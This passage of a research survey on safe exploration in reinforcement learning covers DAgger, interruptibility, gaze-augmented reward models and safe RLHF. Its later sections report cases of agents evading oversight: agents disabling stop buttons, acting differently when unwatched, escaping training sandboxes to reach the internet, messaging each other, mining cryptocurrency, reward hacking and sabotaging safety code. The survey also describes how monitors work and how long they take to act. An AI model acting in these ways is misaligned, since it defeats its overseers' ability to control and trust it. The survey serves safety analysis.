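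The theory of imitation learning puts a number on a related problem. Let T be the number of steps in a task, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's in the states the teacher visits. For a learner that simply copies demonstrations, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound

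$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where J(π) is the learner's expected total cost and J(π*) the teacher's. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

If it stayed in familiar states, this learner would average only one mistake per task. But a single mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited, where the demonstrations don't help and it may make another. If it got every step wrong after its first mistake, it would average about 37. For some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

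Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects corrections in the states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the right action.
3. The learner trains on all the data so far, then returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

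$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + O(1)$$

Here ε is the error in the states the learners visited, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately. If u is 1, the main term is 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 for plain copying. This comparison assumes the same ε for both, although DAgger's learner must handle a wider range of states.

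The advantage also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong step, such as a fall from the clifftop, leads to a cost at every later step whatever the teacher does, u can be as large as T, and the main term is 100 again.

DAgger also creates danger while it collects data, because it allows some failures in training to reduce later ones. In step 2, the teacher labels what the learner should have done but doesn't stop the learner from acting wrongly. Ross and colleagues allow the teacher to control some of the actions, with a smaller share each round, but they report that letting the learner act alone after the first round often works best.

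#### Taking the guide away

Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, tested students both with and without their guide. The guide in their SaGui method is a trained program, not a person, and the student is a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. They let the student act alone in 100 test episodes after each stage of training. "Safe" here means that the average cost stayed within a limit:

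| Who acts in training | Safe in training? | Student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Guide only | Yes | Did not learn a safe and optimal policy |
| Student only | Not at first | Safe |
| Student until the first unsafe event, then guide (SaGui) | Yes | Safe |
| Student, with an expert program that replaces unusual actions (EGPO) | Yes | Not safe |

The students in the first and last rows trained safely but did less well without help. SaGui's student causes the first unsafe event of an episode itself, so it gains some experience of hazards while the guide limits the damage. Yang and colleagues also credit the pull towards the guide's choices with keeping the student safe when it acts alone.

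The timing of the handover also affects safety. When Yang and colleagues reduced the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule, training was no longer safe in the two harder environments. A person who plans to supervise a robot for a fixed period, such as one week, may have the same problem.

Failures without a guide can quickly outnumber those in training. At the rates in their test drives, HACO's car would match its training violations after only about 38 drives alone, and AGSA's car after nine. Xue and colleagues tested their cars on new maps, which probably explains some of these failures.

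### Learning about the supervisor

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, warn that an agent that loses reward when a person interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its stop button. They propose *safe interruptibility*, which requires that an agent learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

Some algorithms already have this property. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, whatever really happens. A similar algorithm called Sarsa replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with that of a′, the action the agent actually takes next, and so updates towards

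$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Suppose a robot can reach a table through a corridor, a trip worth 10, or by a detour, a trip worth 8. On half its trips through the corridor, a person makes the robot turn into a side bay, and the trip is then worth only 2. Sarsa estimates the corridor's value as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so it learns to take the detour, where nobody can stop the robot. Q-learning still estimates the corridor's value as 10. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change to become so.

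However, the program must record the action the robot actually takes. If the robot proposes to go forward and the person makes it turn, Q-learning has to update the value of turning. If it updates the value of going forward instead, that value falls towards 6, and the robot learns to avoid the corridor after all.

This indifference conflicts with the intervention methods that penalise the agent whenever a person steps in. An agent can avoid such a penalty by going where the person can't see it, but when there was no penalty, EGPO's car learned to seek takeovers. An agent that is indifferent to interruptions neither hides from the person nor seeks takeovers, but it also doesn't learn from an interruption that its action was dangerous.

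*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested interruptibility in a small grid where reaching the goal adds 50 points and each step subtracts 1. On the direct route, the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the longer route takes 12. The direct route therefore scores either 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the longer route always scores 38.

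A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the actions it actually takes, learned to press the button. After the researchers modified Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, to update on the action actually taken, it did not learn to press the button.

But the same property can make Q-learning underestimate the risk of its own exploration. In another grid, a flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points and then makes 90% of its moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the trip as if it would walk straight to the goal. With Sarsa's update rule, it learned to avoid the flask. At the stove, where random exploration burns the robot on one visit in fifty for a penalty of 100 points, Q-learning would subtract nothing from the value of going there, whereas Sarsa would subtract about 2 points and might choose another route.

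#### When nobody is watching

Leike and colleagues' *absent-supervisor* environment tests whether an agent behaves the same when no one is watching. A short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can always tell whether the supervisor is there. If so, the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile. Otherwise it loses nothing, but the researchers still subtract 30 points from a separate score that the agent can't see.

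The following totals use the route values in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*:

| Behaviour | Reward when watched | Reward when unwatched | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long way | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always the shortcut | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Shortcut only when unwatched | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The last policy earns the most reward, and both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A person who judged such an agent only by what they saw would find nothing wrong.

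In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of these grids without explaining the rules. All four models in the first test took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28 and a hidden score of 13, close to the row for "always the shortcut". The models' behavior looks more like ignorance of the danger than a response to being unwatched.

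The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training stopped before it had fully converged. These figures are close to those in the last row of the table, so the model had probably learned to avoid the tile in many of the watched episodes while still using it in the unwatched ones. Prompting models to explore only delayed their move to the shortcut.

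Leike and colleagues suggest random inspection as one remedy. If the agent can't tell whether anyone is watching and the probability of an inspection is p, the shortcut earns 47 − 30p on average. The long way earns 41, so it is the better choice when p is above 0.2. The inspections have to be unpredictable, which is difficult if the agent is a robot whose camera can see the person supervising it.

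*Parenting* (2019) describes another approach, in which the agent learns from human feedback and receives no signal for unsupervised actions. It therefore never learns that the shortcut is advantageous when the supervisor is absent. After 50 queries with the supervisor present, the agent took the best route in 96 of 100 trials with the supervisor removed. In the other four, it walked into a wall because it had never seen the grid without a supervisor.

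## Has human gaze been used to train large models?

Researchers have used human gaze to train language models and the large models that control some robots. The trained models agree more often with human preferences, learn in fewer steps or complete more tasks. It is unknown whether they also cause less harm while learning, because most of them learned from recordings and the main trial-and-error experiment measured speed and quality rather than harm.

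Gaze can play two roles. A reader's eyes may rest on "ammonia" in a warning because the word is informative. A person may also look at a cup to direct a robot to pick it up, much as the yellow square directed Sophie's next action. The work on text uses only readers' gaze.

### Predicting how people read

A reader's eyes jump along a line, with pauses called *fixations* between jumps. For each word, an eye tracker can record the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the *total reading time*, which includes any later returns to the word. As in AGIL, a small neural network can learn to predict these measurements, in this case from text, so new examples don't need an eye tracker.

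*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used two such networks. Their training data came from five collections of recordings with 12 to 84 readers each, none of which was made for judging a chatbot's answers.

The gaze-prediction network takes only text as input, so its output can't show which words a particular person looked at when comparing two answers, or why that person preferred one. Predicted gaze can at most give a model some information about how people usually read, which the model would otherwise have to learn from the preferences.

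### Gaze in a reward model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A language model then learns to write answers that score well. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's estimate that a person would prefer the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

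With scores of 2 and 1, this is 73%.

GazeReward, a method by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, gives the reward model predicted gaze as well as text. It converts the gaze values for each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of the same length as the token's own vector, then either places the gaze vectors before the text or adds them to the token vectors.

The researchers trained reward models on about 6,600 pairs of answers from one dataset, OASST1, and 5,900 from another, HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each model preferred the same answer as people did in new pairs, using the best version with gaze:

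| Starting model | OASST1, no gaze | OASST1, gaze | HelpSteer2, no gaze | HelpSteer2, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Every version with gaze beat the same model without it. The table probably overstates the typical gain, because it shows the best of three or six versions and the test sets contained only 416 and 364 pairs. The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from gaze or just from having an extra input. Shuffling the gaze numbers between words would test this.

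Accuracy is a weak measure of safety because it counts every mistake equally, whether the model prefers the worse of two limericks or instructions that could injure someone. The researchers also used RewardBench, which includes safety questions, and the Mistral model's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. But that figure combines safety with chat and reasoning, so the gain may have come from those areas instead.

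*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed how GazeReward represents reading. People take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and more on the right. The new version therefore spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours and learns how far to spread it in each direction. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on a larger dataset, UltraFeedback. The gain on HelpSteer2, from 59.5% to 62.6%, could be due to chance, given how much results varied between six runs.

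The improvement may not come from the likeness to human reading, since spreading the time equally far in both directions gave almost the same result on OASST1 (74.2%). Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading reduces the influence of isolated errors in the predicted gaze, which would also explain why the results became more stable.

*AlEYEgnment* (2025) reports gains from gaze on a narrower task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

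### Dividing one reward among the words

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling* (Galliamov, Titov and Pershin, 2025) used gaze to train the language models themselves. One of its methods, GazeRM, uses a GazeReward-style reward model.

Their other method, GazeDistrib, addresses a different problem. A language model usually receives a single reward after a whole answer, which doesn't show which tokens earned it. GazeDistrib divides this reward R among the n tokens according to their predicted total reading times t:

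$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{t_j}}$$

Suppose the model writes "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and receives a reward of 10. Each word is one token, and the reading times are invented:

| | Never | mix | bleach | with | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading time | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| $e^t$ | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 | 1.65 | 7.39 |
| Share of the reward | 12% | 19% | 31% | 7% | 31% |
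| Reward with GazeDistrib | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Reward without it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The answer earns 10 either way. Without discounting, GazeDistrib leaves every answer's total unchanged, so the best-scoring answers still score best. Like potential-based shaping, it can speed up learning but can't correct the goal. If the reward model scores a dangerous answer above safer ones, the language model will still learn to write it.

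If the model writes "Always mix bleach with ammonia" and receives a reward of −10, the same reading times give "Always" −1.2 and "bleach" −3.1, although "Always" is what makes the answer dangerous. The learning algorithm also credits each word with part of the rewards that follow it, so the total penalty for "Always" will be larger than −1.2. Still, the largest penalties are assigned to the words people read longest, which may not be the words that make the answer wrong.

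This could happen often. In Galliamov and colleagues' analysis, predicted gaze averaged 0.27 for verbs and 0.23 for nouns, but only 0.15 for adverbs, which include "never" and "not", and 0.04 for determiners, which include "no".

The division also depends on the units of t. If the formula used these averages as reading times, each of the five words would get between 17% and 22% of the reward. An almost equal division might also speed up learning, since every token would receive some reward directly. Galliamov and colleagues compared GazeDistrib with a single final reward but not with equal shares, so it is unclear how much gaze contributed. In 2024, Alex Chan and colleagues had already achieved faster learning without human gaze by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention.

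The main results, averaged over three runs, are as follows. "Score" is the improvement over the starting model, as judged by a separate reward model that played no part in the training:

| | Llama, steps needed | Llama, score | Mistral, steps needed | Mistral, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 41.4 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 53.4 | 1.21 ± 0.15 |
| GazeRM | 28.3 | 1.19 ± 0.10 | 29.2 | 1.10 ± 0.31 |
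| GazeDistrib | 22.3 | 1.22 ± 0.12 | 30.6 | 1.16 ± 0.25 |

The models with gaze learned 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as those without it. With another learning algorithm, GRPO, they learned about 1.3 times as fast. Quality hardly changed, and the small differences went in opposite directions for the two models.

The researchers trained the Llama model on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to make an assistant both helpful and harmless. The score doesn't measure these qualities separately, and the researchers did not count harmful answers during or after training. If the model wrote harmful answers at a constant rate per step, GazeDistrib's shorter training would cut their number by 46%. But the rate may well change, as it did when guidance shortened training in Sophie's Kitchen.

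Gaze can also influence exploration indirectly, through a model's starting policy. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a model that answers questions about images first copies examples of reasoning based on human gaze. It then learns by trial and error, without gaze guidance. The gaze examples therefore affect the answers it tries first. Correct answers account for 95% of the reward and the right format for 5%, so a harmful wrong answer loses no more reward than a harmless one.

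### Robots that copy where people look

A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", into robot movements. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) trained such models on recorded demonstrations. It added a penalty, weighted by λ, that compares the model's attention with predicted human gaze in the same way as the coverage-based gaze loss. The robot needs no gaze data after training.

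*GazeAct* (2026) also penalises attention that departs from human gaze, but uses the recorded gaze of people who were controlling the robot remotely. Both studies report higher success rates:

| Test | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Pani and Yang, four sets of simulated tasks | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| Pani and Yang, real robot, cube onto plate | 32% | 44% |
| Pani and Yang, real robot, cup into container | 64% | 72% |
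| Pani and Yang, real robot, several cups | 30% | 40% |
| *GazeAct*, real robot, familiar scenes | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| *GazeAct*, real robot, altered scenes | 40.3% | 50.3% |

Pani and Yang also tested whether the content of the gaze data matters. On one set of simulated tasks, the model succeeded 85.9% of the time without gaze and 95.5% with it. When they replaced the gaze with an even spread over the whole image, success fell to 57.1%. Gaze from a predictor that looks at single images instead of video barely raised success, to 86.3%. These results are much better evidence that human gaze itself helps than those of the reward-model studies.

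The penalty has to be weak, however. Average success was 90.8% with λ at 0.001, 82.2% at 0.01 and 41.6% at 10. Even the weak penalty lowered success on some tasks. The robot went from picking up a bowl next to a plate half the time to doing it every time, but its success with a bowl in a drawer fell from 80% to 73%.

*Gaze Prompts* (2026) instead marks where the robot's operator was looking with a crosshair on the image. After training, a program predicts where to draw the crosshair, so a wrong prediction could mislead the robot while it is working. The penalty methods avoid this risk.

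### Choosing an object by looking at it

*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's live gaze to direct a robot. The operator wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. A program finds the same object in the robot's camera image, outlines it and tracks it until the next keyword. The robot then receives an instruction such as "pick up the outlined object".

Gaze2Act succeeded in 83.5% of attempts on 15 tasks with a humanoid robot, compared with 41.5% for the best of three systems that relied on spoken descriptions. On the ten tasks that required choosing the right object, Gaze2Act chose wrongly 7% of the time, compared with 32% for that system. This may be the most relevant result for safety, since a robot that reaches for the wrong object in a kitchen could grasp a hot pan. But a wrong choice doesn't always cause an accident, and Zuo and colleagues'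 main results don't show how often one did.

The robot was much less reliable when the person chose a new object after the robot had started moving. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 and 5 for two of the other systems. So someone who notices that the first cup is full of boiling water can't count on a glance and a keyword to redirect the robot. Zuo and colleagues also warn that people's eyes sometimes drift to things they don't want.

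This gaze determines the robot's next target, but it doesn't guide exploration because the robot has already finished learning. During training, the robot copied demonstrations in which annotators had marked the targets afterwards. None of these studies uses a person's live gaze to direct what a model tries while it is still learning, the way players directed Sophie.

### Success rates can hide collisions

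Like other agents that only copy recordings, these robots could not hit anything until they were tested. But in a success rate, missing a cup and knocking it off the table count as the same failure.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), an evaluation without gaze, records the type of failure. Octo-Small, a small vision-language-action model, failed all 68 test scenarios. The results add up to 54 missed grasps and 14 collisions, so the robot hit something in about one attempt in five.

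## Does human guidance make reinforcement learning of language models safer?

Human guidance makes a finished language model less likely to give harmful answers, but there is little evidence that it prevents harm while the model is learning. This hardly matters for a model that only writes text, because nobody has to read what it writes in training, but it matters much more for a model that learns by using tools. In 2026, models in training at OpenAI repeatedly got around restrictions. The company responded mainly by isolating the models from the internet and monitoring them with other programs.

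### Answers can be deleted, actions can't

A language model explores by sampling. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the model makes several attempts at each task and the algorithm compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

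Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of eight attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

Suppose one of the eight answers recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The reward model gives it a low score, the program deletes it, and nobody is hurt. A model that learns to use a computer also samples sequences of actions, such as running code or sending a message, but deleting the record doesn't unsend the message. With 10,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 50 actions per attempt, the model takes 4 million actions. If one in a million does damage through a live tool, training causes four accidents.

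The basic method also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent deletes someone's file at action 12 and finishes the task at action 40, training makes the deletion more likely too. The effect is strongest on tasks where attempts that follow the rules nearly always fail, because an attempt that uses a forbidden shortcut may be the only success in its group.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

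RLHF usually includes a brake on how far the model can move from where it began. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and r is the reward model's score. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they differ. The number β sets its price. The policy that maximises this objective is

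$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model recommends a dangerous cleaning mixture 1% of the time and gives safe advice otherwise. The table shows how often the best policy would recommend the mixture if the reward model scored the better answer 3 and the worse one 1, and if it got the two the wrong way round:

| β | Scores are right | Scores are reversed |
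|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | Almost 0 | 99.6% |

A high β limits the damage from a bad reward model, but it also preserves more of the starting model's harmful behavior. The penalty applies equally to harmful and harmless changes, so it protects people only to the extent that the starting model is already safe.

Some newer methods leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model. DAPO, which ByteDance researchers and colleagues published in 2025, drops it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started.

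### A separate cost for harmful answers

A single score for a language model's answers mixes helpfulness with harm. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge the two separately. They trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on comparisons of harmfulness. The cost model also learned from labels marking individual answers as safe or unsafe, so that a positive cost means a harmful answer. They then trained the language model to maximise reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, using a Lagrange multiplier, the same method used for small agents.

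The researchers ran the method for three rounds and, between rounds, added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. People judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers on the evaluation set to be harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Some of this improvement must come from the added prompts and extra training, but the multiplier also outperformed fixed weights on reward and cost.

As with small agents, the multiplier in *Safe RLHF* rises only after harm has occurred, but here the harm is text in a training log that nobody acted on. *Safe RLHF* is one of the few studies with a measure of harm from training itself, because it tracked the average predicted cost of the sampled answers during the first round. If the model used live tools during training, it could do real harm before the multiplier rose, as small agents can.

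Limiting the average cost is a problem even for text. If answers to two prompts have costs of −3 and +2, the average is −0.5 and the model meets a limit of 0, although one answer is harmful. *Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts only the positive part of each cost. The two answers then average (0 + 2)/2 = 1, over the limit, so a very safe answer can no longer make up for a dangerous one. HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, adds a statistical test on separate data after training and accepts the model only if the test shows with high confidence that the cost is below the limit. Both methods address the finished model's answers.

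### Feedback on each step

Judging each step, rather than only the final result, could stop a harmful action from being rewarded because the attempt succeeded. Uesato and colleagues compared these two kinds of feedback on school mathematics problems in 2022. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions whose final answer was correct, down from 14.0% in earlier work. This shows that a correct answer can follow from faulty steps, but not that step-by-step feedback makes actions safer.

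MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, addresses harmful actions more directly. Like TAMER, it relies on a teacher to look ahead. An overseer scores each step by its likely long-term value, and the algorithm doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. In one test, a model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this.

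The method depends on the overseer recognising a bad step when it happens. If the first half of a dangerous plan looks sensible, the overseer will approve it. The tests used programs instead of human overseers, so they don't show how well people would judge the steps.

### Demonstrations and hints

If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO gets no learning signal, but a demonstration can supply one. LUFFY (2025) adds a demonstration to the model's own attempts and compares them as one group. Suppose seven attempts fail and earn 0, while the demonstration earns 1. The demonstration then has an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt has −0.38, so training moves the model towards the demonstration.

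LUFFY also gives more weight to steps that the model would rarely have taken. Under the unmodified rule, a demonstrated token's influence is proportional to its current probability p. LUFFY changes this weight to

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p + 0.1)^2}$$

The weight rises from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with p = 0.01 and falls from 0.9 to 0.09 for a token with p = 0.9. The model therefore learns mostly from the tokens in the solution that it considered unlikely. That's useful in mathematics, but if a demonstration contained an unusual and risky action, the model would learn that quickly too.

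LUFFY scored at least six points higher than earlier methods, averaged across six mathematics benchmarks. Its demonstrations came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than from people. *POPE* (2026), by Qu and colleagues, can use human solutions. It gives the model the beginning of a solution to a hard problem as a hint and lets the model sample the rest. What the model learns this way carries over to problems without a hint.

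Hints, like the marks in Sophie's Kitchen, guide the learner towards success but contain no information about hazards. If a hint raises the chance of success from 1% to 50%, the model needs two attempts on average for its first success instead of 100. With live tools, needing fewer attempts could reduce total failures, but the failure rate could rise or fall, as it did for Sophie.

| Study | Form of guidance | Harm measured in training | Measured in the finished model |
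|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Separate labels for harm | Average predicted cost of sampled answers | Share of harmful answers |
| Uesato and colleagues | Feedback on steps | None | Reasoning errors |
| MONA | Approval of each step | Cheating in simulated tasks | Cheating in simulated tasks |
| LUFFY | Demonstrations from another model | None | Mathematics scores |
| *POPE* | Beginnings of solutions | None | Mathematics scores |

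### Forbidden actions in training runs

The clearest evidence of harm during training comes from companies' reports on their own models. In *Let It Flow* (2025), researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent, during reinforcement learning, had used training machines to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised outside connection, without being asked to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity.

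OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger case from May and June 2026. In several training runs, agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. During a run that contributed to one of these models, the agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also rose. OpenAI measured the rates of these behaviours over the course of training, which most studies of guidance do not do, but the report gives no comparison with a run under different guidance.

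OpenAI also found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. The copying therefore counted as a success in training, and a person who looked only at the result might have approved it too.

What a model learns from such successes can affect its behaviour after training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers took a model that already knew some ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. The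 human instruction therefore reduced failures after training but not during it.

A second incident at OpenAI, on 20 September, also happened in training. An agent had to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), its searches failed, so it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and sent a test question to an outside chatbot. When that worked, it sent 18 more questions.

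OpenAI pointed out that the reward already penalised this behaviour correctly. But a penalty, like the kitchen robot's −100, can't prevent the first attempt and only makes later ones rarer.

Human oversight was also slow. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the incident within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed. That failure left people unsure whether the run should have ended, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

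### The July break-in happened in evaluations

The best-known incident of 2026 happened during an evaluation rather than in training, so the agents' actions weren't being reinforced. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents had fewer safeguards than released models have, and OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls of its production system could reduce attacks on infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

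The incident is still relevant to exploration because one of the models responsible came from the May and June training runs. OpenAI thinks the behaviour reinforced in those runs may have contributed to the incident, but it hasn't shown how much.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. Before it, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. This suggests that hints could make training safer. If agents look for forbidden routes mainly when they are stuck, a hint that makes the task solvable would remove much of their reason to do so. Nobody seems to have tested this. OpenAI has instead chosen to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, which gives an agent with no honest solution an alternative to cheating. The company's August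 account describes the new rewards but gives no failure rates for training with them.

A third kind of case arises during use, outside training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that occurred while employees were using a long-running model. The company paused access, then restored it for some users after adding a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions.

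### Pauses and safety cases

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. The September incident led OpenAI to stop training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

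Pausing training prevents failures during the pause, but it lowers the failure rate afterwards only if people use the time to fix something. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) describes its replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

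Between the September incident and the restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers should review the document and each be able to veto the run.

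Human judgement would then apply to a run of perhaps millions of actions at once, so the quality of the assumptions is crucial. The September run already had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was false. Like a shield built on an incomplete model of the kitchen, the safety case could not protect against a route it had left out. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure that the proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than current practice if companies carry it out in full.

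Later announcements partly concern the pace of development rather than exploration. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it says are unrelated to any incident. In pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text and takes no actions, so the delay doesn't directly prevent accidents like September's.

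### Too many actions for people to watch

In SPARC and HACO, each learner had a teacher who watched every action. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. If each agent takes one action every ten seconds, together they produce 3,000 actions a second. If a person needs five seconds to judge an action, 15,000 people would have to be working at any moment. Doing this around the clock would take 63,000 employees working 40-hour weeks, or 6,300 if only a tenth of the agents were learning.

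People who can check each of an agent's actions often stop doing so. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but people who approve nearly every request may easily stop reading them. All these figures come from ordinary use, not training.

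Companies therefore use programs as monitors, much as the Blocker replaced the researcher in the Atari experiments. In the system that OpenAI describes, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger programs, which examine the actions and the available reasoning. People get involved only if these programs raise an alert. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If the alert is critical, teams then have another 30 minutes to either show that it is false or pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

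An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, and could have taken 900 during the two and a half hours in September. OpenAI has since built a central control that, according to IT之家, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent acting at the same rate could take three or four actions in that time. SPARC's teacher had two seconds to intervene before the agent acted.

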